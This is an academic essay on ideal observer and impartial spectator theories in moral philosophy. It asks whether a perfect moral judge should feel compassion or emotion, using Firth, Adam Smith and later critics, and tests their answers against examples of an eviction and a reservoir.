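# Ideal observers and impartial spectators: what the perfect moral judge should feel

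## What an idealized moral judge is meant to do

Several theories in moral philosophy explain right and wrong by how an imagined judge would react. On these theories, an act is right when a judge better informed and less biased than any actual person would approve of it. Philosophers usually call this judge an ideal observer or, in an older Scottish tradition, an impartial spectator. Defenders of these theories agree that the judge must be well informed and impartial, but they disagree about what, if anything, the judge should feel.

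Roderick Firth, an American philosopher, proposed in 1952 that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. According to *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory* (Campbell, 2018), Firth's observer is omniscient, omnipercipient (able to imagine all the relevant facts vividly and at once), disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise human.

Nearly two centuries earlier, Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) had given this role to an impartial spectator, an imagined, informed bystander with no stake in the case. The spectator judges by sympathy. He imagines himself in another person's situation and approves of that person's feeling if he can go along with it.

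*Sentiments and Spectators* (2014) traces the habit of reading Smith's spectator as an ideal observer largely to Firth. The reading is still controversial, as Kawall (2006) acknowledges in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, but the two figures have enough in common for one description to fit both.

### Ordinary judges and ideal ones

Both proposals refine something people do all the time, which is to discount moral opinions from people who are uninformed, self-interested or angry. Suppose a landlord who is herself in debt has a tenant who stopped paying rent after his child died. The law lets her evict him, but she wants to know whether it would be right. A neighbour who knows only about the arrears tells her to go ahead. So do her creditor, who stands to gain, and her brother, who is in a rage after a shouting match with the tenant. The tenant's sister calls the idea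 monstrous, but she doesn't know that the landlord may lose the building. The landlord has a reason to discount each of these opinions, so they give her little guidance.

People discount their own judgments in the same way. In a passage Campbell quotes, Firth observed that we sometimes step down as judges because we "cannot satisfactorily imagine or visualize some of the relevant facts". Someone who has never had a child might decline to judge the eviction for that reason.

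Smith compared correcting bias to correcting eyesight. The woods and mountains outside his window took up less of his view than the room he was writing in, but he did not conclude that they were smaller, because he had learned to imagine seeing them from elsewhere. Our own interests likewise seem larger to us than other people's. We correct for this by looking at both "with the eyes of a third person", and we do it so habitually that we hardly notice.

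Idealization carries these corrections further than any actual person could. If hearing about the child's death improves the neighbour's judgment, and hearing about the landlord's debt improves it again, continuing in this way leads towards a judge who has heard everything. In Smith's account, as Ben-Moshe reconstructs it in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, people want to deserve approval as well as get it. Because the bystanders around them keep turning out to be misinformed or to have something at stake, they imagine a bystander without those faults. Firth took idealization to its limit and accepted that his observer would resemble a partial description of God. Ben-Moshe objects that such a being is so far from human sensibilities that we no longer understand how it would react or why its verdicts should move us.

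Rage does not fit the pattern as neatly as ignorance and bias do. The landlord is right to wait until her brother has calmed down, but his advice would not necessarily keep improving until he felt nothing. If he could hear about the dead child without any emotion, she might well trust him less. The everyday practice gives a clear reason to keep a judge's fury out of the verdict, but no comparable reason to keep out every emotion.

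### The schema

Theories of this family share a form:

> x is right if and only if, and because, judge S would have reaction R to x.

Campbell states nearly the same formula for moral value in general. Philosophers call a theory of this form response-dependent because it makes a moral property depend on somebody's response. In the formula, x is the thing being judged, usually an act, though it can be a motive, a character trait or a state of affairs. S is the judge, with whatever knowledge and temperament the theorist specifies. R is the reaction, such as approval or desire, that determines whether x has the moral property. Some philosophers add a letter for the circumstances in which S reacts. Applied to the landlord's case, the formula might be that evicting the tenant is right if and only if, and because, a fully informed and impartial judge would approve of it.

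A theorist can define S and R in many ways. Campbell's S is informed, rational and benevolent, with a psychology otherwise as simple as those traits allow, and his R is any attitude that does not aim at truth, which includes desires but excludes beliefs. The formula is circular, and so useless, if S is defined as whoever judges correctly, so Ben-Moshe rules out describing the judge in terms of getting the right results.

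The response-dependent view of morality is modelled on accounts of colour. John Locke, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, treated colours as powers in objects to produce certain sensations in us. On a view like his, a red thing is red because of how it looks to a normal viewer in good light, and a person looking at it under a street lamp can still get its colour wrong. The response-dependent view likewise ties morality to minds but allows moral opinions to be wrong. The landlord's brother and everyone in the building can be mistaken about the eviction because none of them is S.

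The contemporary philosopher John McDowell takes the comparison with colour seriously but thinks it breaks down at one point. A virtue *merits* admiration, whereas a red thing merely causes an experience of red. He therefore thinks the formula should mention the reaction that would be fitting, not just S's actual reaction. Campbell replies that fittingness adds nothing once the judge is good enough, because an ideal judge will value just what it is fitting for that judge to value. He admits that he has no decisive argument here. His reply also makes more depend on the description of S, since anyone who wants to do without the idea of merit has to choose the judge's traits so well that nobody would think to ask whether the reactions are deserved.

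### Constituting and tracking

The words "and because" separate two jobs that a judge might do. A judge *constitutes* rightness if the judge's reactions make acts right, and *tracks* rightness if those reactions reliably detect a rightness that is there anyway. Votes constitute the winner of an election, while an exit poll that matches the result every time only tracks the winner. Kawall places Firth's kind of theory on the constituting side, where acts are right precisely because the observer favours them. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates raises the same issue about the gods when he asks whether they love what is holy because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it.

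Without "and because", the schema would fit both a judge whose approval makes acts right and one whose approval is only evidence that they are right. Even perfect agreement between the judge's approval and the rightness of acts would not show which explains the other. Ben-Moshe argues that the spectator's responses constitute moral facts, but he does not claim to have refuted the realist, who holds that moral facts are independent of anyone's attitude and that a good spectator's responses are only evidence of them.

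What a judge should feel depends on whether he tracks moral facts or constitutes them. If he tracks them, we should give him compassion if it helps him find the facts and take it away if it obscures them. If he constitutes them, there are no moral facts for him to consult before he reacts. Ben-Moshe considers the worry that such a judge, having stepped back from every local standard, would have no basis for judging at all. The judge still has the arrears, the debt and the death in front of him, and something in his make-up must turn them into a verdict. A feeling is an obvious candidate. A change in a constituting judge's temperament could also change what is right, while the same change in a tracking judge could only make him more or less reliable.

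### A standard and a procedure

This may seem no help to the landlord, who is neither omniscient nor impartial. Linda Zagzebski, a philosopher of virtue and religion, objects that it is hard to imagine being omniscient, and harder to imagine how one would then respond. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, in explaining David Hume's view, adds that people's guesses about the observer's reactions would differ just as their guesses about the facts do, so they would still have no common standard.

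Kawall answers that the critics mistake a standard of correctness, which fixes which verdicts are correct, for a procedure for reaching verdicts. The schema supplies only the standard, and it leaves people free to reach their verdicts by talking to others, taking advice or following habit. Kawall cites Cynthia Stark's remark that Firth nowhere tells people to emulate the observer when they reason about particular cases. A father who runs into a burning house for his child acts rightly if an ideal observer would approve, even if he never thinks about observers, and perhaps more admirably if he doesn't. People who want to know the observer's verdict need only predict it, just as we can predict what a bat will do without having its echolocation.

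Kawall also distinguishes right acts from justified ones. Suppose the tenant had told nobody about his child, and the landlord, after asking with reasonable care, believed he had simply stopped paying. Evicting him might be wrong by the standard but still justified, and she would deserve no blame.

The distinction shows that we need not become the judge, but it does less to show that we can predict him. Kawall's best evidence that we can is that well-informed people of good character already serve as guides. His example is Dorothy Day, who opened a house for the homeless in New York in 1933 and spent her life among the poor. She treated the suffering of others as important and took no interest in irrelevant facts about distant galaxies, so a virtuous ideal observer presumably would do the same. This inference is good if the observer shares her compassion as well as her knowledge, but her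 reactions are a much weaker guide to those of an observer without compassion. We therefore need at least a rough idea of what the judge feels in order to predict him.

### Four things people call feeling

The word "feeling" covers at least four things that bear on a moral judge, and they can come apart.

Sharing another person's emotion means feeling some of it oneself, such as grief when he grieves or anger when he is angry. Hume and Smith called this sympathy, and Smith deliberately broadened the word to cover fellow-feeling with any passion, including joy and resentment. The usual word today is empathy. Ben-Moshe notes that it entered English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*. What we share depends on what we know. Smith remarked that when we see a furious man without knowing what provoked him, we side with the people he is furious at.

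Benevolence is concern that things go well for others, for their own sake. It is different from sharing their feelings. A doctor can care about a frightened patient without being frightened, and a man can catch a crowd's panic without caring about anyone in it. Campbell makes his own ideal judge benevolent, but finds no benevolence in Hume's or Smith's description of theirs. Smith's spectator becomes fond of benevolent people because he imagines receiving their kindness, but he need not start out benevolent himself. Firth considered giving his observer love and compassion but decided against it, because whatever value they have in a judge seems to lie in the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with them. Readers have missed this, including the Oxford moral philosopher R. M. Hare, who described the ideal observer as equally benevolent to everyone affected and cited only Firth for the view.

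Vivid imagination, which Firth called omnipercipience, is the ability to picture the facts in detail, including what other people are going through. A skilled torturer may have plenty of it. Smith believed that imagining being in pain causes some of the distress, and more of it the livelier the picture. If he was right, human beings who vividly imagine another person's pain also share it a little. It is harder to say whether this must be true of every possible judge, and the answer determines whether Firth's observer can combine perfect imagination with dispassion.

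Approval is the reaction, the R of the schema. Smith attributed it to whatever power of the mind makes us prefer one course of conduct to another and call the one right and the other wrong. Approval can involve little feeling. In one of his examples, a stranger passes us in the street in deep distress, and we learn that his father has just died. We approve of his grief at once, though we may be busy and feel almost nothing, because we know from experience that we would sympathize if we stopped to consider his situation. Smith concluded that even here approval rests indirectly on sympathy. A sceptic could say the example shows that we can approve without sympathizing.

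A judge of the eviction could have almost any combination of these four. A judge who only imagined both people's situations would know exactly what the tenant's evenings are like and how it feels to open the landlord's post, but might still be indifferent to both. A judge who shared their emotions would feel the grief of one and the dread of the other, though the strength of each feeling may have little to do with who stands to lose more. Smith noticed that plain poverty arouses little compassion while a fall from riches arouses a great deal, so a sympathetic bystander might feel sorrier for the landlord about to lose her building than for a tenant who never had one. A judge who cared about the welfare of both would want neither ruined, but would still have to decide how much the unpaid rent and the landlord's legal right count. According to the schema, if a judge did all of this but neither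 approved nor disapproved, the eviction would be neither right nor wrong. Which of the four does a judge of this case need?

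## Firth's ideal observer and the meaning of dispassionate

Firth explicitly gave his observer only one of these four, vivid imagination. The observer must also react in some way, because his reaction settles the moral question, but Firth did not require him to share anyone's emotions or to wish anyone well. Firth did require the observer to be dispassionate, which some readers take to mean free of personal grudges and attachments, and others free of emotion altogether.

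### The form of the analysis

In *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), Firth presented his theory as an account of what ethical statements mean. "The eviction is wrong" means that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. Firth called the reaction that counts the ethically significant reaction. Other reactions the observer might have, such as boredom with the case, have no bearing on whether the eviction is wrong.

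The British philosopher Jonathan Harrison objected that "nothing answers to the description" of an ideal observer. Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) quote the remark in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, which proposes software that would advise people somewhat as an ideal observer might. Firth could accept Harrison's point, because his analysis concerns only how an ideal observer would react if one existed. Salt in a sealed jar is soluble even if it never touches water. Likewise, it can be true that an ideal observer would disapprove of an act even if no such observer ever exists. Firth called his analysis dispositional for this reason. He also called it objectivist, meaning that an ethical statement can be true even if no conscious being exists.

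Campbell explains that Firth used "absolutism" in his title to mean only that his analysis is not relativistic. He did not mean that moral rules, such as a ban on lying, hold whatever the circumstances. Firth counted an analysis as relativistic if it essentially contains egocentric terms, such as "I" and "my", whose meaning varies with the speaker. Suppose "The eviction is wrong" meant "I disapprove of the eviction". The tenant's sister could then call it wrong and the landlord's brother could deny it, and both would be speaking the truth, just as one person can truly say "I am hungry" while another truly says "I am not". On Firth's analysis they contradict each other, because both are talking about the same observers. Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, wanted to keep most of the analysis but give up its absolutism.

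Because Firth's analysis is absolutist, he needed a list of traits complete enough to determine the observer's reaction, and he could not leave speakers to fill it in for themselves. If two observers could both have these traits and still react differently to the eviction, it would be false that every ideal observer would disapprove and also false that every one would approve.

### Where the traits come from

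Firth drew the ideal observer's traits from the reasons people already have for discounting one another's moral opinions. Each reason implies a trait that a better judge would have, and Firth imagined a judge to whom none of these reasons could apply.

Taliaferro (2005), in *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics*, offers a way to check whether a trait belongs on the list. He thinks it would be peculiar for someone to disapprove of an act while believing that she has the non-moral facts wrong and would approve if she had them right. It would also be peculiar if she believed that only her partiality made her disapprove. Taliaferro uses the point to defend a more modest theory, in which the observer's traits describe the moral point of view but do not define "right". The point supports Firth's traits just as well, because an ideal judge should not have a fault that a person cannot comfortably admit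 to while keeping her verdict.

Taliaferro also reports a recurrent charge that Firth's procedure is circular, because Firth picks out the traits of a *good* judge and so seems to rely on a moral ideal to explain morality. The charge would succeed if the finished description contained words like "good" or "fair". But Firth can use evaluations to find the traits and then leave them out of the description. A restaurant owner might ask which wine tasters people trust, discover that those tasters don't smoke, and from then on hire non-smokers. "Doesn't smoke" describes a taster without mentioning good taste. Firth likewise tried to describe his observer in purely psychological terms.

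A more practical difficulty is that the same judge often has several faults. A furious judge is often ill-informed, and one with money at stake has usually not tried hard to imagine the other side. To find out what each trait contributes, we have to vary them one at a time. Suppose a council is deciding whether to flood a valley for a reservoir that would bring clean water to a city but drive eighty families from their homes. Six people judge the plan, each lacking exactly one of Firth's traits.

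### Knowledge and imagination

Firth's observer is omniscient about non-ethical facts. One of the six judges fails only this requirement. She vividly pictures everything she has heard about the valley and the city, has no stake in either and is perfectly calm, but nobody has told her that the city's present water contains lead.

Taliaferro explains a non-ethical fact as one that a person can know without thereby knowing its moral status. Examples are the fact that eighty families would lose their homes and the fact that most of them think the plan unjust, which is a fact about their opinions. The injustice of the plan would be an ethical fact. Firth keeps such facts from the observer because his account of wrongness would be circular if the observer already knew which acts were wrong. Some descriptions mix the two kinds of fact. If a surveyor cheated the families, the observer would have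 to know what the surveyor said, what he intended and what they lost by it, and then judge without help that this was cheating.

Firth's observer knows every fact, even the weight of every stone in the valley, which nobody seems to need in order to judge the plan. To give him only the *relevant* facts, a theorist would first have to say which facts are relevant, and that is already a piece of moral theory. Someone who thinks families have a special claim to land their ancestors farmed will want the observer to know how old the farmhouses are, while someone who thinks only health and income matter will leave that out. As Giubilini and Savulescu point out, a criterion of moral relevance would assume an answer to the question Firth's definition was meant to settle. An observer who knows everything needs no such criterion, because he can respond to whatever moves him. Campbell gives his own observer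 only the relevant facts, so he needs an account of relevance that does not draw on morality.

Omnipercipience is a separate requirement because a person can know a thing without picturing it vividly. Another of the six judges has read the whole file. She could say how many of the eighty families have small children and how each of them will feel on the day they leave, but she knows this only as a list of facts. The file is complete and accurate, so more information would not make her a better judge.

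An omnipercipient observer also pictures everything at once. A judge might spend the morning imagining the families packing and disapprove of the plan, then spend the afternoon imagining children drinking the city's water and approve of it. Both pictures would be accurate, but her verdict would depend on which came last. Firth's observer has both in view together. No human can do this for a large case, which is one reason people write lists and sleep on their decisions.

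### Disinterested, consistent and otherwise normal

Firth used "disinterested" to mean that the observer has no interest in any particular person or thing as such, though he can still want things. We can usually detect a particular interest by trying to describe what the person wants without using a proper name or a word like "my". A judge who wants the valley spared because eighty families would lose their homes passes this test, since she would want the same for any eighty families in that position. She would fail if her reason were that one of the families is her own. Among our six, the one excluded only by this trait owns shares in the firm that will build the dam. She wants the money, though she feels nothing in particular about the plan or the people in it.

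The test concerns the form of an interest, so it allows some interests that most people would call biased. Someone who cares more about city people than farmers, or more about men than women, whoever they happen to be, can describe what she wants without using a name. Firth's definition therefore excludes favouritism towards individuals more reliably than prejudice for or against a kind of person, and his treatment of emotions has the same gap.

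A consistent observer reacts in the same way to the same act whenever he considers it. This excludes a judge who approves of the reservoir on Tuesday and disapproves on Thursday, though she has learned nothing since and nothing has upset her. A stronger requirement, that the observer react alike to all similar cases, would need a list of the similarities that matter, which would bring back the problem of relevance.

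Finally, the observer is normal in other respects, or "otherwise human", as Campbell puts it. The remaining judge of the reservoir knows and pictures everything, favours no one and judges consistently, but she responds only to the shape of things. She approves of the reservoir because it would give the map a smoother outline. The other five traits don't exclude her, because they don't describe what the observer responds *to*, which Firth leaves to ordinary human psychology.

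The last trait, normality, therefore matters more than its vague wording suggests. Campbell remarks that his observer and Firth's have no traits in common except perhaps a kind of rationality. Campbell's observer is benevolent by definition, so he doesn't need a normal human psychology. Firth does not include benevolence, so any concern his observer has for the eighty families must come from his being normal.

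### Dispassionate

People expect an impartial judge to keep both his interests and his emotions out of the verdict. The sixth judge in the reservoir case cannot stand the engineer presenting the plan, his voice, or the way he taps the microphone. She does not want him to fail and has nothing to gain if he does, but everything he proposes strikes her as arrogant, and she disapproves of the plan. A requirement that judges be disinterested would not exclude her, because an interest is a kind of wanting and she wants nothing from the case.

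One might reply that irritation always comes with some want, perhaps a wish to see the man embarrassed. If psychologists established that emotions sway our judgments only through the wants that accompany them, a disinterested observer would already be free of their influence, and the fourth trait would be redundant. Firth allowed for this possibility but still listed the trait separately. His theory is safer as a result, because it doesn't depend on whether that psychological claim is true.

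Omniscience does not remove all of emotion's distorting effects either. Giubilini and Savulescu cite evidence that people who fear an outcome come to think it more probable than it is. An omniscient observer would not make this mistake, because he would know the actual probability. But the judge who dislikes the engineer may have no false beliefs about the reservoir. Her irritation acts directly on her approval, and a separate trait is needed to remove this effect.

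On the narrow reading, a dispassionate observer has no emotions aimed at particular individuals as such, while on the wide reading he has no emotions at all. Commentators seldom say which they mean, but their phrasing tends to favour one or the other. Giubilini and Savulescu write that we fall short of Firth's observer because we are not immune to the distorting influence of "some emotions", which suggests something close to the narrow reading. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, seems closer to the wide one. Harrison had suggested a revised theory in which the judge is still dispassionate, and Rankin argues that the judge should be passionate instead, because passion gives a motive for action and keeps ethical decisions within human grasp. Her proposal is a complete reversal only if a dispassionate judge has no passions, since on the narrow reading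 he could already have many.

Firth defines "dispassionate" narrowly. He modelled the definition on his definition of "disinterested", so the observer is incapable of emotions such as jealousy, self-love and personal hatred, which are directed at particular individuals as such. The rest of his theory would allow an observer with no emotions at all, which would be closer to Immanuel Kant's idea of a purely rational being, but Firth's analysis does not require this.

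Firth's remarks on love and compassion also suggest that "dispassionate" does not mean free of all emotion. In a passage that Campbell quotes, he wrote that it would not be "a logical mistake" to attribute these virtues to the observer. If "dispassionate" did mean free of all emotion, adding compassion would seem to be a logical mistake, since the observer would both have an emotion and have none. The remark is only supporting evidence, because Campbell connects it with circularity, the worry that a theory of morality should not mention virtues in describing its judge, and because someone could hold that love and compassion are dispositions to help which involve no feeling. But neither point is a reason to prefer the wide reading.

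The definition is also stricter in one way than the everyday idea of a dispassionate judge. Most of us would call a magistrate dispassionate if she knew she loathed the defendant but set the feeling aside and gave a fair sentence. Firth's definition excludes her because it requires an observer who never has the feeling.

On the narrow reading, the observer can feel an emotion if it would stay the same with different people involved. If a judge pities the landlord's tenant but would pity anyone whose child had died, she does not pity him as that individual, and the observer could feel the same. The observer could not share a father's pity for his own son if the father would not pity another boy in the same trouble. Similarly, the observer could be angry at anyone who lied to a grieving man, but could not share the rage of the landlord's brother. Even if the brother would be furious with *anyone*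 who shouted at him, that description still refers to him. Firth's absolutism excludes words like "I" and "my" from the meaning of moral statements, and the requirements of disinterest and dispassion exclude the same kind of self-reference from the judge's motives.

Like the definition of "disinterested", this one allows some emotions that a judge should not have. Contempt for the poor, for example, is not aimed at anyone in particular. Racist feelings are also aimed at a group, and Giubilini and Savulescu mention research in which racist intuitions distorted the judgments of people committed to equality. The observer's other traits prevent some bad feelings, since a passing black mood would make him inconsistent and a permanent one would make him abnormal. But an observer with full knowledge and a vivid imagination could still feel a steady contempt for tenants who fall behind with the rent,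 and such contempt is common enough that "normal" may not exclude it. This is the best reason to prefer the wide reading, which would rule out this contempt along with every other emotion.

It would also remove the pity, and by Taliaferro's check this seems to go too far. The landlord would sound odd if she said "I think I should evict him, but I wouldn't if I didn't despise people in debt", because she would be giving her listener a reason to ignore her. She would not sound odd in the same way if she said "I think I should let him stay, but I wouldn't if I felt nothing at all". She may believe that her feeling responds to something in the case that a person without feelings would miss. This leaves open whether such a person would miss anything, or could react at all. But in the ordinary practice from which Firth took his traits, people seem to exclude more than the narrow reading does and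 much less than the wide one.

### Why Firth left out love and compassion

On the narrow reading of "dispassionate", Firth's ideal observer may feel compassion, so Firth needed a separate argument for leaving it off the list of the observer's defining traits. He argued that compassion's value to a judge lies in the knowledge and disinterestedness that go with it. An observer can have both without being compassionate, "however superior as a person" a compassionate man may be.

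The argument has some force. Compassionate people often do judge better, and an obvious explanation is that they find out more. They ask the tenant why he stopped paying rent, and he tells them, because people confide in those who seem to care. They are also less self-absorbed, so they give less weight to their own convenience. Similarly, a warm doctor may make better diagnoses because patients describe their symptoms to her more fully. But a cold doctor who had the complete list of symptoms ought to do just as well, and Firth's observer always has all the facts.

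(Love fits the argument less well than compassion does. People who love someone usually know a lot about him, but they are seldom disinterested where he is concerned. Firth must have had in mind something like charity towards people in general, since an observer without particular attachments cannot love anyone in particular.)

We can test the argument by holding constant the things that are supposed to explain compassion's value. Suppose two judges consider the eviction. Both know about the arrears, the debt and the dead child, and both can vividly picture the tenant's evenings and the landlord's. Neither has any tie to either party. The only difference is that one feels equal compassion for the landlord and the tenant, and the other feels none. If Firth is right, the compassionate judge should be no better than the other.

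Suppose they disagree about an eviction. The compassionate judge disapproves of evicting the tenant this month, because the landlord could manage a little longer without the rent and the tenant would lose the rooms his child lived in. Her colleague sees all this just as clearly but isn't troubled by it, and he approves because the rent is owed and the law is on the landlord's side. Neither has overlooked a fact or favoured either side, so the disagreement must come from her compassion. Compassion can therefore contribute something to a verdict that knowledge and disinterestedness don't.

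Firth's argument gives him no grounds for saying that compassion has distorted her verdict, because he traced the value of compassion to two things that she has in full. He would need a new reason to count her compassion as a fault, and that reason would require him to ban compassion outright, which he declined to do. If he instead accepted both judges as ideal, then not every ideal observer would approve of the eviction and not every one would disapprove. On his analysis, the eviction would then be neither right nor wrong, merely because two well-informed and impartial people differ in temperament.

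Firth's best reply is that the second judge does not fit his description of the ideal observer. The observer has to be normal except where the other traits require otherwise, and a normal human being who vividly pictures a bereaved man losing his home minds at least somewhat. If this is right, the colleague who doesn't mind at all fails the sixth test, normality, and the two judges could not differ as sharply as I have supposed.

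Firth is then refusing only to add more compassion than people ordinarily have. That is reasonable, but it relies on ordinary human concern, which his list of traits never mentions, to make the observer respond to suffering. On the wide reading, the observer would lack that concern to the extent that it is an emotion, and Firth could not give this reply.

The doctor comparison also fails in an important way. The patient has a particular illness whatever the doctor feels about it, so once the doctor knows all the symptoms, her warmth doesn't help her identify it. If the observer only tracked rightness, Firth could likewise say that the observer's feelings add nothing once he has all the facts. But if his reactions constitute rightness, as they do on Kawall's reading, there is no independent answer for him to find. What he minds, and how much, then helps determine what is right, even when he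 knows all the facts.

The comparison of the first two judges shows that a judge needs some concern as well as knowledge and disinterestedness, but it does not show that this concern has to be an emotion such as compassion. A third judge could have no warm feelings but steadily want both the landlord and the tenant to do well. She might disapprove of the eviction for the same reasons as the compassionate judge, without feeling anything.

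## Whether a judge without emotion could know enough or react at all

The last of these judges pictures both sides of the eviction and wants the landlord and the tenant to do well, but she feels no emotion about either. There are two reasons to doubt that anyone could judge this way. Someone who has never felt grief may be unable to understand what the tenant is going through. And a judge without emotions may be unable to react, however much she understands.

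### The knowledge argument

Some of the facts that Firth's observer has to know and vividly imagine concern what people feel, so a critic can argue as follows:

1. Full information about a case includes what it is like to be the people in it, for example what the tenant's grief is like for him.
2. Nobody can grasp what grief is like without feeling it or having felt it.
3. An omnipercipient judge grasps everything that full information includes.
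4. An omnipercipient judge therefore feels grief or has felt it, and cannot be wholly without emotion.

The best-known support for the claim about full information is the philosopher Frank Jackson's 1982 story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she goes outside and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Similarly, a scholar of bereavement could have read every study and be able to predict how badly the tenant will sleep, yet never have lost or missed anyone. If her own child died, she too would seem to learn something, namely what grief is like.

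David Lewis, an American philosopher, replied that Mary learns no new fact when she sees the tomato, but gains the ability to recognize, remember and imagine red. If he is right, an omniscient observer could know all the facts without knowing what grief is like. But this does not help Firth, because he also requires his observer to be omnipercipient. Omnipercipience is an ability to imagine things, so an observer who could not imagine grief would not qualify.

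The claim that we have to feel grief to understand it is easier to attack. Hume thought that a man who had seen every shade of blue except one could probably picture the missing shade. Likewise, a judge who has grieved for her parents can perhaps imagine grieving for a child. Lewis allowed that surgery or magic could, in principle, give someone the ability to imagine an experience she had never had.

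Neither reply helps the dispassionate judge much. Hume's man can imagine the missing shade because he has seen similar ones, but a judge who had never felt any emotion would have no similar feelings to work from. Lewis's surgery shows that the premise is not a necessary truth, but Firth's observer is supposed to be otherwise human, and human beings learn what grief is like by grieving. The premise is therefore reasonable for Firth's observer, though not for every possible judge.

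### Remembering and imagining

Even so, the argument allows the judge to be calm now, provided she has felt emotion in the past. People can remember what a toothache was like without their teeth hurting. A judge might know what grief is like in the same way, from a bereavement twenty years ago.

Toothache may be too easy a case, though. Recalling an emotion seems more likely than recalling a toothache to bring some of the feeling back, since people who vividly recall being humiliated often blush again. Physical pain is also not an emotion, so a judge who had burned her hand but had never been afraid or sad could be dispassionate even on the wide reading and still not know what the tenant's evenings are like.

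Hume and Smith disagreed about whether imagining an emotion always means feeling some of it. In *Moral Agent and Impartial Spectator*, Harman (1986) takes Hume to hold that thinking of someone as in pain is having a painful feeling yourself, located in your image of that person. If so, no judge could imagine the tenant's grief and feel nothing. Harman illustrates Smith's disagreement with a man who is terribly upset about a scratched knee. We can understand perfectly well how upset he is without sharing his agitation.

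The example of the scratched knee shows that we can understand an emotion without sharing it. But everyone who understands this man has been upset about something, so the example doesn't show that someone with no emotional experience could understand the emotion.

If the knowledge argument required the judge to feel each emotion while imagining it, Firth's list of the observer's traits would be inconsistent, even on the narrow reading of "dispassionate". In the eviction case, the landlord's brother is enraged at one particular tenant. An omnipercipient observer, who must vividly imagine this rage, would then have to hate the tenant, but Firth says that his observer is incapable of personal hatred. Firth therefore needs the observer to be able to imagine an emotion vividly without feeling it.

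### Could one mind hold it all?

In *Omnisubjectivity* (2013), Linda Zagzebski argues that an omniscient God would have to grasp every conscious being's experience completely and accurately, as if from that being's own point of view. She calls this omnisubjectivity and models it on human empathy. A woman who empathizes with a friend's fear of an operation takes on something like a copy of the fear and imagines it from her friend's position, but she remains aware that the operation and the fear are her friend's. On Zagzebski's account, God does this perfectly for every conscious being. God can therefore grasp what it is like to hate someone without hating anyone, because the copy never becomes God's own attitude.

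An accurate copy would have to feel like something. Otherwise it would leave out what the experience is like, which is the kind of thing Mary had to leave her room to learn. A judge modelled on this God would therefore have some inner experience. But Firth could reasonably say that being dispassionate concerns only the judge's own emotions, and that the observer can imagine the brother's rage without becoming angry with the tenant.

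Experiences that depend on ignorance are harder for an omniscient judge to copy. In *Some Reflections on Moral-Sense Theories in Ethics* (1945), the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad mentions a person who crosses a field at twilight and is afraid of a scarecrow, which he mistakes for a man pointing a revolver at him. The walker's terror depends on believing in the gunman, and an omniscient observer cannot believe in him. Zagzebski can say that the observer copies both the belief and the fear without adopting either. But people at a frightening film do something similar, and what they feel is arguably not what they would feel if the danger were real.

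David Sobel, Connie Rosati and J. David Velleman have raised related doubts about a different kind of theory, which holds that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel considers someone who has spent her whole life in an Amish community. Her experience of that life depends partly on never having known another, so nobody who has sampled all the alternatives can have it. If the fully informed person samples lives one after another, the earlier ones will affect how she experiences the later ones. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she must eventually recover all the memories to compare them, and it is unclear why we should trust a comparison made in that condition.

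Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), argues that how a life feels from the inside depends on the character of the person living it. A recluse and a politician enjoy different things partly because their characters differ, and perhaps no one character could appreciate both lives as they do. Someone who changed enough to appreciate every life might become so different that her preferences would no longer have any authority for the person she had been.

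In *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), Velleman criticizes the idea of being vividly aware of all the facts, because the same fact can be presented in ways that move us differently. In the reservoir case, a judge could watch a film of the eighty families leaving or look at a map with eighty houses crossed out. Both might be accurate, but they would probably affect her differently.

Rosati's worry about authority is a weaker objection to Firth than to the theories she discusses, because Firth's observer is not an improved version of any particular person. Sobel's example, however, applies easily to his observer. An old farmer may never have lived outside her valley, while a girl in the city may have moved six times. The observer has to picture both lives at once, but the farmer's fear of moving depends partly on her not knowing what the girl knows. Firth could answer that the observer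 holds copies of both experiences side by side, as Zagzebski's God would. Velleman's point would still apply, because Firth would have to say which of the many vivid pictures counts as the ideal one.

This answer also raises a problem for Firth, who relied on ordinary human psychology to explain why the observer would mind when a bereaved man loses his home. No human being can hold in mind what thousands of lives are like for the people living them, so the more Firth's observer resembles Zagzebski's God, the less we can infer about him from his being otherwise human.

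Even a judge who managed all this would not have reached a verdict. He would have copies of the tenant's dread of leaving, the landlord's dread of losing the building, and the brother's wish to see the tenant on the street, but none of these is his own view of the eviction.

### The reaction argument

According to the reaction argument, a judge who was dispassionate in the extreme would have no view of his own at all:

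1. An act is right or wrong because of how an ideal observer would react to it.
2. The relevant reactions are favourable or unfavourable attitudes, such as approval and disapproval.
3. Nobody has such an attitude without some emotion, or at least some concern about how things go.
4. A wholly dispassionate observer has neither emotion nor concern.
5. A wholly dispassionate observer therefore favours and opposes nothing, and no act is right or wrong.

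If an act were permissible whenever an observer without emotion failed to disapprove of it, torture would be permissible too.

Some people who think that the judge only tracks rightness, and that his reactions don't make acts right, can accept an unfeeling judge. Broad describes one, a being without "pro-emotion" or "anti-emotion", his terms for the feelings that go with judging acts right and wrong. This being can generalize, draw inferences and see that one thing necessarily follows from another, and even enjoys a neat argument. But when it judges that an act is wrong, it feels nothing against the act and has no desire to avoid doing it. Broad could find no contradiction in this description.

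Broad was assuming for the sake of argument that the eighteenth-century moralist Richard Price was correct. Price held that some acts are fitting responses to a situation and others unfitting, and that reason can tell which are which, much as it recognizes mathematical truths. Broad's being can judge without moral emotion because acts are already fitting or unfitting before she judges them. On a theory like Firth's, the observer's reaction makes the act right or wrong, so she would have no basis for judging.

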